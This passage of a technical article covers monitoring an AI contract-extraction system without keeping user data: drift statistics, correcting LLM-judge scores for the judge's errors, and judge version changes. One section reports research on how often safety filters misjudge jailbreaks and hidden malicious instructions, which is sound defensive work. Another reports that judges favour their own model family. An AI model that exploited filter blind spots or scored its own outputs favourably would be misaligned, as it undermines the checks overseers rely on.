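| Population stability index | Σ (*p* − *q*) × ln(*p* / *q*) | 0.169 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | ½ Σ *p* ln(*p* / *m*) + ½ Σ *q* ln(*q* / *m*) | 0.021 |
| Overlap | Σ min(*p*, *q*) | 80% |

Dates contribute (0.5 − 0.7) × ln(0.5 / 0.7) = 0.067 to the stability index, and renewal terms contribute (0.5 − 0.3) × ln(0.5 / 0.3) = 0.102.

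The chi-squared test checks whether chance could explain the change. With two types and no real change, the statistic exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time, so chance cannot plausibly explain a value of 1,905. However, trivial changes also become statistically significant when there are enough requests. At 10,000 requests, a change from 70% to 70.9% is enough. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example with another standard test, in which a change from 50% to 50.5% in samples of 100,000 had a *p*-value of 0.15%.

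The stability index comes from banking, where lenders use it to check whether current borrowers still resemble the ones they built a risk model on. It becomes infinite if a type was empty in one period and not in the other. The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this because it can't exceed ln 2, or 0.693. Some software reports it in bits (0.030 here) or reports its square root (0.145), so a threshold from one tool may be wrong for another. Overlap is the easiest to explain, since 80% means a fifth of the distribution has moved.

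### The weak basis of the usual thresholds

By convention, a stability index below 0.10 needs no action, 0.10 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and anything above 0.25 indicates a substantial change. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces these thresholds to Lewis's 1994 book on credit scoring and calls them arbitrary. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) points out that people use them without regard to how often they cause false alarms or miss real changes.

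Even when nothing has changed, the index averages about (*k* − 1) / *n*, where *k* is the number of types and *n* is the number of requests. With 18 types and 100 requests, the average is 0.17, which is also the index for a shift from 70/30 to 50/50. With 10,000 requests, it is 0.0017. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on a dataset that didn't change, with a threshold of 0.2. The index raised false alarms on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on 29 days with 100, and on fewer than two with 200.

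A low index doesn't rule out an important change either. In one of du Pisanie and colleagues' simulations, six of ten customer attributes shifted by about five percentage points, and the average default rate rose from 9.92% to 10.67%, but none of the six had an index above 0.025. The only attribute with an alarming index had an infinite one, although its distribution hadn't changed.

Simulation can provide better thresholds. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe how to draw many samples of the right size from the old shares, calculate the chosen measure for each, and set the threshold at the value that only 5% exceed. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), which monitors language models that choose between fixed options, also sets its alarm levels by simulation, so that at most 5% of streams without a shift raise an alarm. One of its three detectors needs only categories, because it uses a chi-squared test to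 compare the model's last 50 choices with their usual frequencies. Simulated thresholds limit false alarms but don't show whether a change matters. Potgieter and colleagues propose testing whether any share has moved by more than a tolerance chosen in advance, such as five percentage points. Their tolerance can't exceed the smallest type's old share, so an operator with many rare types would have to merge some.

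### Separating a change in mix from a change in quality

Suppose the system succeeds on 90% of dates and 63.7% of renewal terms. If 70% of the requested fields are dates and the rest are renewal terms, the overall success rate is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 63.7% = 82.1%. If the mix shifts to 50/50, the overall rate falls to 76.8%, even though the system handles each type as well as before. An engineer who saw only the overall rate might look for a fault in the latest release.

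The overall rate is the sum of each type's share *p* times its success rate *r*. Any change in it therefore splits exactly into two parts:

- **Mix part:** Σ (change in *p*) × (average of old and new *r*)
- **Within-type part:** Σ (change in *r*) × (average of old and new *p*)

The two parts can cancel each other out. In the last row below, the system got worse at both types, but the total didn't change because users asked for more dates.

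| | Dates | Renewal terms | Total | Mix part | Within-type part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70% of requests, 90% succeed | 30% of requests, 63.7% succeed | 82.1% | | |
| Only the mix changes | 50%, 90% succeed | 50%, 63.7% succeed | 76.8% | −5.3 points | 0 |
| The parts cancel | 90%, 85% succeed | 10%, 56.1% succeed | 82.1% | +5.5 points | −5.5 points |

This could easily happen, since users who keep getting bad renewal terms may stop asking for them. The mix part would then be a symptom of the fault, even though it appears in the calculation as an improvement. A negative mix part also matters, because at the 50/50 mix about five more requests in every hundred fail, whatever the cause.

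The mix part can't exceed the share of requests that moved multiplied by the gap between the best and worst types' success rates. In the example this is 20% × 26.3 points, or 5.3 points. An operator can use this limit to choose a tolerance. If success rates range from 50% to 100%, a two-point movement in the shares can change the total by at most one point.

Misclassified requests make this split less accurate. The imperfect classifier from earlier counts some renewal terms as dates and some dates as renewal terms. When the true mix moves from 70/30 to 50/50, the measured success rate for "dates" falls from 87.8% to 85.4% because a larger share of them are really renewal terms, and the rate for "renewal terms" falls from 67.0% to 65.2% because a smaller share are really dates. These figures assume that the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to whether the extraction succeeds. About 2.2 of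 the 5.3 points now look like a decline in quality, even though quality hasn't changed.

The same formula works with customers in place of field types. This matters for contract extraction because one customer who uploads 500 leases with a 40-field template adds 20,000 field requests, all with the same mix of types. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella separated the two explanations differently. The share of conversations in which users expressed feelings or reflections was growing, and they wanted to know whether new users were responsible. They compared the first and last three active months of 449 users and found that the share rose by 13.7 points within the same users. Only 35% of the conversations their classifier put in this category belonged there, so the size of the rise is uncertain. Such comparisons require records that link each user's or customer's requests.

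### Failures in small types

If a type makes up 1% of requests and its success rate falls from 90% to 40%, the overall success rate falls by only half a percentage point. At the overall rate of 82.1%, reliably detecting a fall that small takes about 92,000 requests both before and after the change, or about nine days of traffic on each side at 10,000 requests a day.

If the operator counts the type separately, 17 requests of that type in each period are enough for the same 80% chance of detection, even with a correction for small samples. At 100 such requests a day, 17 arrive in about four hours. Watching 18 types at once requires a stricter test to limit false alarms, but this only raises the number needed to about 30.

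The advantage disappears if the failing requests have no type of their own. If they all count as DATE, which makes up 27.7% of requests at Box, the success rate for DATE falls by 1.8 points. Detecting that drop takes roughly 4,300 DATE requests in each period. More types make localised failures easier to find, though very small categories reveal more about individual customers.

### Changes that leave the type counts the same

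Requests of the same type can become harder. One of Han and Jalagam's test contracts states no end date, so the model has to work it out by adding 50 days to 2 February 2024. The model answered 24 March, which Han and Jalagam call correct, but the correct date is 23 March because 2024 was a leap year. This field would count as DATE, just like a date printed on the first page. If more customers upload contracts like this one, the share of DATE stays the same but its success rate falls. The decomposition then shows a within-type decline although the system hasn't changed.

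New languages and layouts cause the same problem. The operator can make some of these changes visible by adding fixed entries to the request record, such as the document's language, whether it is a scan, and its page-count range. The operator can then treat "dates in scanned German leases" as a type, but has to think of the right entries beforehand.

A change in what a field means is even harder to detect. A customer's "Renewal date" field might change from meaning the day a new term starts to meaning the last day to give notice. The field type, its share and the documents all stay the same, but the correct answer changes.

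Monitors that read the text can look for changes nobody predicted. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) built monitors that keep updating a hypothesis about what has changed. They tested the monitors on AI-drafted clinical notes and doctors' edits to them, taken from a San Francisco hospital system in the 60 days before and after a known model update. The adaptive monitors detected the update much faster than monitors that tracked a fixed measure. One version, whose hypotheses were yes/no questions, showed that after the update doctors less often restructured notes or removed unnecessary content, which a count of notes by department would not have revealed.

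Because these monitors learn from past notes and repeatedly re-score a set of 30 notes from before the change, they suit an eyes-off arrangement better than zero retention. But once someone has found a useful yes/no question, perhaps by using donated documents, software can answer it during each request and record only the answer.

Inputs can change without quality falling. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) found that shifts in medical images did not always make a model perform worse, and that a confidence measure computed from the model's outputs tracked its performance more directly. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a monitor designed to ignore harmless shifts, but it needs the live inputs and access to the model's last layer, which an operator using a provider's model may not have.

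Confidence is easier to record than text because it is a number. *SHIFT-JEV* calculates several confidence measures for every decision, including the gap in probability between the two most likely options. An operator could log this gap for its type classifier if the model reports probabilities. If the classifier forces a new kind of request into DATE, the number of decisions with a small gap might then grow, even if the share of DATE barely changes.

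## Judge scores and how to correct them for the judge's errors

Field-type counts and confidence values can show that something has changed, but not whether the answers are right. An operator that can't keep content relies mainly on a judge to check correctness.

### Scoring a request before deleting its content

Take the earlier lease that takes effect on 1 March, for which the model returned 12 February, the signing date. Scoring this answer *in flight*, before the server deletes the content, takes five steps:

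1. The server gives the judge the lease, the field's instruction (to find when the contract takes effect) and the extracted value.
2. The judge applies a *rubric*, a written set of criteria. Here the rubric should ask whether the lease takes effect on 12 February, and not merely whether that date appears in it.
3. The judge returns one entry from a fixed list, such as `correct`, `wrong`, `missing` or `cannot_tell`.
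4. Software checks that the reply is on the list and adds it to the request record. It records any other reply as `judge_error`.
5. The server deletes the lease, the extracted value and everything else the judge wrote.

If the judge replies with a sentence, Step 4 keeps any lease text in that reply out of the record. The operator should report `cannot_tell` and `judge_error` results separately. When difficult documents cause these results, leaving them out raises the pass rate.

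Ordinary software can also decide the verdict. *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (Fujita, Nishiyama and Sakuma, 2026) tested whether models keep personal details as vague as instructed, for example by naming someone's country but not their city. The judge, which wasn't told the limit, only listed the details that an output revealed, and a fixed rule then decided whether they were too specific. In the same way, a judge could find the lease's effective date without seeing the extracted one, and software could compare the two. The extracted date then can't sway the judge, but the judge loses the advantage of a proposed answer to check.

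### Kinds of score, and how many requests to score

A pass/fail score is the easiest to correct because the judge can make only two kinds of mistake. A graded score, such as Box's 0 to 1, can distinguish a misspelt party name from the wrong party. But an average of 0.80 could mean that every answer is slightly doubtful or that a fifth are completely wrong, so the operator also needs the distribution of scores. Judges may also use only a small part of the scale. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a judge scored 298 responses from 1 to 5 and gave 192 of them a 5.

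A single verdict on a whole document is of little use when the template has 40 fields. If each field is right 82.1% of the time, independently of the others, only about one lease in 2,700 is entirely correct. Scoring each field instead gives the operator a separate rate for each field type.

Scoring every request gives the most data but costs the most. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) puts a strong judge at $0.00156 per call and a cheap one at $0.000195, for about 600 tokens of input. At 10,000 requests a day, the strong judge would cost $15.60 a day. Running the cheap judge on every request and the strong one on a random tenth would cost $3.51. Leases are much longer than 600 tokens, so the actual costs would be many times higher.

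With a one-tenth sample, the daily margin grows from ±0.75 to ±2.4 points, and a field type that makes up 2.2% of requests gets only 22 scores a day. Under zero retention, the operator has to choose the sample as requests arrive and can't score more requests later if one type looks odd. Separate rates still help when samples are small. In Li's simulations, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline within one topic, even when the strong judge scored 30% of items, but monitors for each topic could detect it at the same cost.

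### What is lost without written explanations

The judge can still write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, as long as the server then deletes the reasoning and any quotations in it. Kumar and colleagues numbered the sentences of the source and made the judge cite a sentence for every error it reported, which cut false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer.

An operator that keeps only the judge's scores mainly loses descriptions of faults the rubric didn't anticipate. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Its judge gave a pass or fail for intent, brand voice and personalization, and could add a note about a suspected bug. It wrote 125 notes on 220 test conversations, and 114 of them described faults in confirming orders or keeping track of the cart. The rubric had no criterion for either, and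 the judge recorded 113 of the 114 under brand voice. From the scores alone, an operator would have concluded that the agent had a tone problem.

Scores also don't help if nothing acts on them. Human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in 100 of the agent's test conversations, and the automatic check meant to block bad versions caught none of them. Zhang and colleagues found that this check responded only to crashes, missing replies and failed hard-coded tests, not to the judge's scores.

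A longer list of fixed codes can replace some of the information in the judge's explanations. For contracts, the list might include `wrong_clause`, `wrong_party`, `arithmetic_error` and `other`. Engineers can draw it up by reading the judge's explanations for documents that contain no user data.

### What the judge has to receive

A judge can't detect that 12 February is wrong unless it receives the lease. Kumar and colleagues measured how much source material matters by running the same judge and prompt on the same items with and without it. Their seven public datasets cover question answering, summaries, translation, instruction following, fact-checking and arithmetic, and already have labels or answer keys.

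They report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of faulty items the judge flags and the share of good items it doesn't flag. A judge that guesses at random would score about 0.5.

| Test | Without the source | With the source |
|---|---|---|
| 1,100 factual claims, three judges | 0.565–0.587 | 0.775–0.795 |
| News summaries, one judge | 0.565 | 0.769 |
| Question answering, one judge | 0.645 | 0.852 |
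| Long-document summaries, one judge | 0.689 | 0.700 |

On the factual claims, the best judge without the source did far worse than the worst judge with it, although their prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. For news summaries, the source mainly reduced false alarms. With the article, the judge flagged 31% of correct sentences instead of 80%, but it also found slightly fewer of the real errors. The last row matters for contracts because a judge may use a long document poorly even when it receives all of it.

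The judge may need only a small part of the document, if software can find the relevant sentences. In a test on 166 answers, the three source sentences closest to each claim made up 11% of the source. Given only these sentences, the judge found 98% as many errors as with the full source, but false alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. When the judge received everything except those sentences, false alarms nearly tripled.

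This could be a problem at Box, where software selects passages for the extracting model and the judge receives the same input. If the software leaves out the renewal clause, the extractor returns nothing, and nothing in the judge's input shows that a clause is missing. Han and Jalagam found that selecting passages with the help of the correct answers raised F1 on CUAD from 0.82 to 0.90, so poor selection probably causes a good share of the errors. A judge that searched the full document itself could catch some of them.

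Giving the judge a correct reference answer can make it less accurate. When Kumar and colleagues gave it a human-written summary along with the news article, balanced accuracy fell from 0.769 to 0.618. They think the judge flagged accurate sentences because the reference summary had left those facts out. A reference did help on questions with a single right answer, such as most questions about contract dates.

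### Judges that favour their own model family

A judge may score answers from its own model or related models too highly. This bias is hard to measure because a good model's answers may deserve high scores.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) measures self-preference by comparing how a judge ranks its own medical answer with how other judges rank the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the others did, including a Qwen model whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) also found self-preference in every judge of images and text that it tested. Judges based on Qwen favoured related Qwen-based models in nine of 12 pairings.

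Other results on whether judges favour their own model or family are mixed. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 each gave their own answers the highest average score. Claude 4.7 also preferred GPT 5.5's answers to its own, so GPT 5.5's self-preference may partly reflect better answers. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points compared with the other judges, but a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own family. *CAREBench* (2026), which tests how models handle risks to children, found no strong self-preference except when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only judge. That judge was also the least stable and agreed least with human raters.

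A constant bias makes the quality score too high but leaves its trend usable. But when the operator switches to an extracting model from the judge's own family, the score may rise even if the answers are no better. Kim and colleagues averaged the scores given by models from three companies, which reduces the bias but requires three judge calls per answer.

### Deriving the correction

Two numbers describe the errors of a pass/fail judge. *Sensitivity* is the share of correct outputs that it passes, and *specificity* is the share of wrong outputs that it fails. The dashboard's pass rate includes the correct outputs that the judge passes and the wrong ones that it passes by mistake:

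observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the same correction used for field-type counts. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies it to judges.

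Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, and the extractor's true accuracy is 85%. The judge passes 0.90 × 85% + 0.30 × 15% = 81% of outputs. The formula recovers the true accuracy, since (0.81 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 85%.

As with field-type counts, the judge's score shows only part of a real change. If accuracy falls by five points and the judge's error rates stay the same, the score on the dashboard falls by 0.60 × 5 = 3 points.

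Now suppose customers start uploading a new kind of document. Accuracy falls to 80%, and the judge gets worse at spotting errors, so its specificity drops to 0.50.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 85% | 80% |
| Pass rate on the dashboard | 81% | 82% |
| Corrected with the old error rates | 85% | 86.7% |
| Corrected with the new error rates | 85% | 80% |

The score on the dashboard rises while the system gets worse. Correcting the score with out-of-date error rates exaggerates this false improvement, because the correction divides the one-point rise by 0.60, turning it into a rise of about 1.7 points.

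Box's results on CUAD give an example. If the judge "passes" a value when it returns the same value itself, the earlier bounds imply a sensitivity of at least 0.96 and a specificity between 0.39 and 0.51. With error rates like these, a ten-point fall in accuracy would lower the pass rate by only 3.5 to 5.1 points.

A judge's error rates measured on one model's outputs may not apply to another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions, where Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5's. Raw scores from the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points. The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers, with a sensitivity + specificity − 1 of 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. An operator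 risks the same mistake by applying error rates measured on an old extractor to a new one.

The correction fails completely if the judge passes everything. Sensitivity is then 1, specificity is 0, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The operator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from outputs that people have labelled as right or wrong, so both are uncertain. Leaving out small-sample adjustments, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the 95% margin as

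±1.96 × √[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *t*² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *t*)² *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀ ] / (*s* + *c* − 1)

Here *p* is the observed pass rate over *n* requests, and *t* is the corrected rate. The judge's sensitivity *s* is estimated from *m*₁ correct outputs, and its specificity *c* from *m*₀ wrong ones.

In the 85% example, with 10,000 requests, the margin would be ±1.3 points if the error rates were known exactly. If they are estimated from 100 correct and 100 wrong outputs, it is ±8.7 points, too wide to detect a five-point fall. More live requests barely help, since nearly all the uncertainty comes from the labels. Using about 140 correct and 60 wrong outputs instead narrows the margin to ±7.7 points, because most live outputs are correct, so sensitivity matters more. Narrowing it to ±2 points would take about 4,900 labels.

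If people could label 200 randomly chosen live outputs, their labels alone would give a margin of ±4.9 points. For corrected judge scores to do better at 85% accuracy, the judge would need sensitivity and specificity of about 0.91 or higher, assuming the two are equal. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a public collection of human votes between pairs of model answers, and none was accurate enough to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier dataset. Under zero retention, nobody can label ordinary live outputs, so the judge's error rates have to come from other documents, which the next section covers.

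*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies this correction to a model that judged whether pairs of comments from different scientific reviewers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, the model's sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968, and the paper uses these rates to correct results for 65,704 pairs. It accounts for uncertainty by recalculating each result 10,000 times with slightly different error rates and samples of papers. The correction still assumes that the error rates are the same for all 65,704 pairs.

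### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of that name, combines many judge scores with a few human labels without estimating sensitivity or specificity. People label a random sample of the outputs, and the judge scores both this sample and all the rest. The estimate is

human pass rate on the sample + *w* × (judge's pass rate on all outputs − judge's pass rate on the sample)

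In the original method, the weight *w* is 1. Suppose people find 86% of 200 sampled outputs correct, while the judge passes 82% of the sample and 81% of all outputs. The estimate is 86% + (81% − 82%) = 85%. The judge's lower pass rate on all outputs suggests that the sample was slightly easier than the rest, so the method lowers the human figure by one percentage point.

A later version, PPI++, chooses the weight that gives the narrowest interval. For the example judge, the best weight is about 0.5, which gives a margin of ±4.2 points, compared with ±5.0 at a weight of 1 and ±4.9 for human labels alone. The judge's scores therefore narrow the interval about as much as 80 extra human labels would. If a judge is useless, the best weight is close to zero, and the estimate relies on the human labels. PPI++ is therefore more robust than the correction formula, which becomes unstable when the judge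 is poor. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, although it estimated a lead of 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends the method only if the squared correlation between the judge's scores and the human labels is at least 0.4, and considers a judge too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The example judge, at 0.30, falls between these thresholds. Arawjo's software also does not calculate results from fewer than 15 human labels. Arawjo warns that high agreement with people does not justify using raw scores. In the paper's simulations, tests on raw scores found differences that didn't exist, and for many measures of agreement on numeric scores, this risk was highest when agreement was almost perfect.

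The labels have to come from a sample that represents live traffic. If the operator instead labels documents chosen for their difficulty, the extractor might be right on only 60% of them. The judge passes 66% of these outputs and 81% of live ones, so with a weight of 1 the estimate is 60% + (81% − 66%) = 75%, although the true accuracy on live traffic is 85%. The correction formula would still give 85%, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on difficult documents. Each method can fail where the other works, and an operator that can't label live outputs can't directly check which one to trust.

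The labelled outputs also shouldn't be the ones used to develop the judge. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) notes that the method is valid only if the predictions were made independently of the data used for inference.

### When the judge changes

A new version of the judge can change the scores on the dashboard even if the monitored system stays the same. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version changes in models that score essays. All five changed how strictly the models scored, sometimes in opposite directions within one model family.

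In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three models score the same machine-learning research proposals. The new Qwen model was more lenient than the old one by about a third of a standard deviation, and the result for Gemma was uncertain. The new Mistral model gave 93% of proposals the same score but wrote a different, specific explanation for each proposal, so the fault was in turning its assessment into a number. The same Mistral version still distinguished good work from bad on code reviews, so a judge that passes tests on one kind of document may fail on another.

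Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 judge calls before a switch. The audit distinguishes three kinds of change, and zero retention limits how the operator can respond to them.

| Change in the scores | Zhang and Yang's remedy | Under zero retention |
|---|---|---|
| All move up or down, in the same order | Adjust the scores | Possible |
| Outputs change order | Re-score old items with the new judge | Impossible for past requests, so start a new trend line |
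| Most outputs get the same score | Don't use the new judge | Possible |

To avoid unplanned changes, an operator can *pin* the judge, which means requesting a specific version instead of whichever is newest. The prompt, rubric and settings have to stay fixed too, because even rewording the prompt without changing its meaning partly restored the spread of the Mistral scores. Pinning doesn't remove all variation. Han and Jalagam saw results differ between runs even at temperature zero, the setting meant to minimise randomness. Pinning also works only until the provider retires the version.

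Before switching to a new judge, the operator can run both judges on the same live requests. Suppose that, of 10,000 outputs, both judges pass 78%, only the old one passes 3% and only the new one passes 6%. The old pass rate is 81% and the new one is 84%, so the switch will raise the reported pass rate by three points, give or take 0.6. This doesn't show which judge is right, because the extra 6% could be correct outputs that the old judge failed or wrong ones that the new judge passes. The operator can find out by running the new judge on outputs that people have already labelled.

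The overlap has to happen before the old judge is retired, because zero retention leaves no past traffic for the new judge to re-score. Even with an overlap, adding three points to older results is only an approximation, because the difference between the judges may vary by field type.

Providers can also change a judge without notice. To detect this, Li has the current judge regularly re-score the same set of human-labelled outputs. Because the outputs and labels never change, the judge must have changed if the gap between its scores and the labels moves by more than chance allows. If this alarm and the main quality alarm go off close together, Li's rule attributes both to the judge, even though the system may have declined as well. The method detected an unannounced switch between two Gemini models in all 60 test runs. A common alternative, which retests the most recent scores after every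 new result, raised false alarms in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

A fixed set wouldn't reveal the fall in specificity from 0.70 to 0.50 in the earlier example, because the judge hadn't changed. It made more mistakes only on a new kind of document that the set doesn't contain.

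## Checking the monitor without labelled production data

Suppose, as in the last example, that a judge starts missing more errors because customers are uploading a new kind of document. The operator can't discover this by having people label the new outputs as right or wrong, because people aren't allowed to read them. It has to measure the judge's error rates on other material and work out how far the results apply to live traffic.

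### Labelled data from elsewhere

The simplest substitute for labelled production data is a collection that people have already labelled, such as CUAD, but live documents may differ from it. Extraction at Box scored 0.82 on CUAD and 0.43 on leases, and the judge's accuracy might differ just as much between CUAD and live documents.

Security filters decide whether a prompt is harmful or an attack. Faulkner and colleagues tested how well detection of these filters' errors carries over to unfamiliar data. Their predictor, CorrectGuard, learns from prompts that people can read and label, and could then check a filter's decisions about prompts that people can't read.

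The 13 public datasets in the study cover harmful requests, attempts to get around a model's safety rules, malicious instructions hidden in documents, attempts to extract information, and harmless prompts. To imitate unfamiliar traffic, Faulkner and colleagues built a predictor from 12 datasets, tested it on the thirteenth, and repeated this with each dataset held out in turn. The most accurate predictors were versions of GPT-5.4 that received an instruction and ten labelled examples. The table shows the best version's results for each filter, averaged over the 13 held-out datasets.

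| Filter | Filter's accuracy | Predictor's accuracy | Filter's errors found | Datasets where the predictor helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 58% | 84.0% | 72.1% | 11 of 13 |
| Qwen3Guard | 68% | 78.9% | 60.8% | 6 of 13 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 69% | 82.7% | 62.0% | 9 of 13 |

Here "helped" means that the predictor was right more often than someone who trusted the filter every time. For Qwen3Guard, the average gain was 11 points, but the predictor helped on fewer than half of the datasets. An operator can't tell whether it would help on its own traffic. For Granite Guardian, one of the two datasets without an improvement was OpenOrca, the study's only "benign" dataset and probably the closest to ordinary traffic.

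The predictors were also poor at estimating how often a filter was right overall. Faulkner and colleagues trained smaller models to give a probability that each decision was correct, and these probabilities were off by at least 21 percentage points on average. For example, a model might give a group of decisions an 80% chance of being right when only 59% were. If most of these errors are in the same direction, an operator who averages the probabilities will misestimate the filter's accuracy by nearly as much.

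Ranking decisions from most to least trustworthy worked better. When one of these models, a fine-tuned Phi-4, checked GPT-OSS-Safeguard, the highest-ranked fifth of decisions were correct about 37 percentage points more often than the lowest-ranked fifth. By accepting only the highest-ranked decisions, an operator could keep 37.5–52% of all decisions, depending on the filter, with an error rate of 15%, compared with an error rate of 33–44% without ranking. But finding the cut-off for a 15% error rate requires labels, so a live operator would have to take the cut-off from other data. A safer use of the ranking is to send the lowest-ranked decisions to a stronger, more expensive judge.

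Ranking gets much worse if software may not read the text either. Faulkner and colleagues used noisy fingerprints for this case. With these, an operator who tolerates a 10% error rate could keep 14.4% of GPT-OSS-Safeguard's decisions and less than 2% of those from the other two filters. With the best predictors available without this restriction, the operator could keep 24–36%.

An operator can run the same kind of test on its judge if it has several labelled collections. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 on all of them, but its specificity ranges from 0.50 on one to 0.80 on another. If the judge passes 81% of live outputs, the correction formula gives an accuracy between 77.5% and 87.1%, depending on which specificity is used. Pooling the collections would produce a single figure that hides this uncertainty.

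### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Some methods estimate accuracy from the system's own confidence, without a judge. In 2022, Saurabh Garg and colleagues proposed one called *average thresholded confidence*. Suppose the extractor gets 85% of fields right in a labelled collection. The operator finds the confidence level that 85% of all fields in the collection exceed, say 0.62. If only 78% of live fields exceed 0.62, the method estimates live accuracy at 78%. The request record needs one extra number per field.

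This method fails when the system is confidently wrong. If a customer's "Renewal date" field came to mean something else, as in the earlier example, the extractor would be as confident as before, so the estimate wouldn't change even if every answer were wrong. Garg and colleagues showed that any method of this kind has to assume something about how the data have changed.

Another approach is to train a separate model to predict which answers are correct. Faulkner and colleagues describe work by Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), who trained such a predictor on answers from several language models and found that it could also assess other models. Its probabilities became less reliable on new kinds of data. Examples from the new data helped, but an operator under zero retention doesn't have such examples.

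### Public conversations

For chat systems, WildChat is the usual stand-in for live traffic. *WildChat* (2024) describes two free chatbots, based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, that required no account and asked users for consent to collect and share their conversations.

Chatterji and colleagues checked the classifiers in their study of ChatGPT against people's labels on WildChat, because nobody was reading users' own messages. The study sampled about 1.1 million conversations, and software first removed personal details from them, according to Harvard Business School's AI Institute.

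*What the Methodology Really Tells Us*, a critical post on the Thoughtful Technologist blog, points out that this check covered only 149 conversations and that the people often disagreed with each other. The usual measure of agreement is kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The human labellers reached 0.46 on the topic of a conversation and only 0.13 on the quality of the interaction. If people agree this little about quality, their labels can't show whether a quality classifier works. Labels for contract dates would be more reliable, since two lawyers will usually agree on when a lease takes effect.

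Judging whether a chatbot completed a task is also difficult. For *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), two people labelled 300 WildChat conversations as completed, partially completed or not completed. They agreed on 62% of the labels, compared with about 49% expected by chance (kappa 0.25).

GPT-4o-mini's labels for the same conversations agreed with one person's 52% of the time and with the other's 39%. The sample contained equal numbers of each GPT-4o-mini label, although some labels are much rarer than others in WildChat. After adjusting for this, the study estimated agreement across the whole collection at 72% and 81%. The classifier's agreement with the same person can therefore be 39% or 81%, depending on the mix of conversations. The classifier also mostly measured whether a request was concrete enough to complete, and a message like "Hi" is not. The success rate it reports on a dashboard would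 rise if users just started making more concrete requests.

Anthropic also used WildChat before a study of about 4.5 million Claude conversations. It revised its definitions and prompts until Claude and human labellers agreed more than 80% of the time. Raw agreement can be high by chance when a category is rare. If a person and a model each apply a label to a random 10% of conversations, they will agree 82% of the time. Agreement also tends to be too high when measured on the same conversations used to improve the prompt, so the operator should set some conversations aside for a final check.

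An automated measure that agrees well with human ratings on several datasets may not do so on the next one. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) compared automated measures with human ratings on about 50 conversations from each of five datasets. In one dataset, the automated measures flagged 72% of conversations as related to an assignment, while the human raters flagged 7%.

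Ai2, the research institute that hosts WildChat, warns that the dataset's users were mostly developers or people connected to the IT sector, and that anonymity may have encouraged conversations they would avoid elsewhere. An operator whose customers are landlords therefore has little reason to expect the same error rates.

### Synthetic documents shaped by real statistics

An operator can also write test documents that resemble its users' documents without copying them. Cotterill's *How to improve search without looking at queries or results* explains how Canva built the synthetic search tests mentioned earlier, which check whether users can find their own designs again.

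Canva gave GPT-4o a realistic topic and a type of design, such as a presentation or an Instagram post, and had it write a title and then the text. Canva drew the types at random in the same proportions as in real designs, and used aggregate statistics to give the text a realistic length. Length matters because longer texts contain more words that could match a search. Software then built a query from words in the design and often made it harder by misspelling words, replacing them with synonyms or having GPT-4o rephrase the query.

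Because each query came from a particular design, Canva knew the right answer without human labelling. To test the ranking, it added wrong designs that were hard to tell apart from the right one, such as older drafts or designs containing only some of the words in the query.

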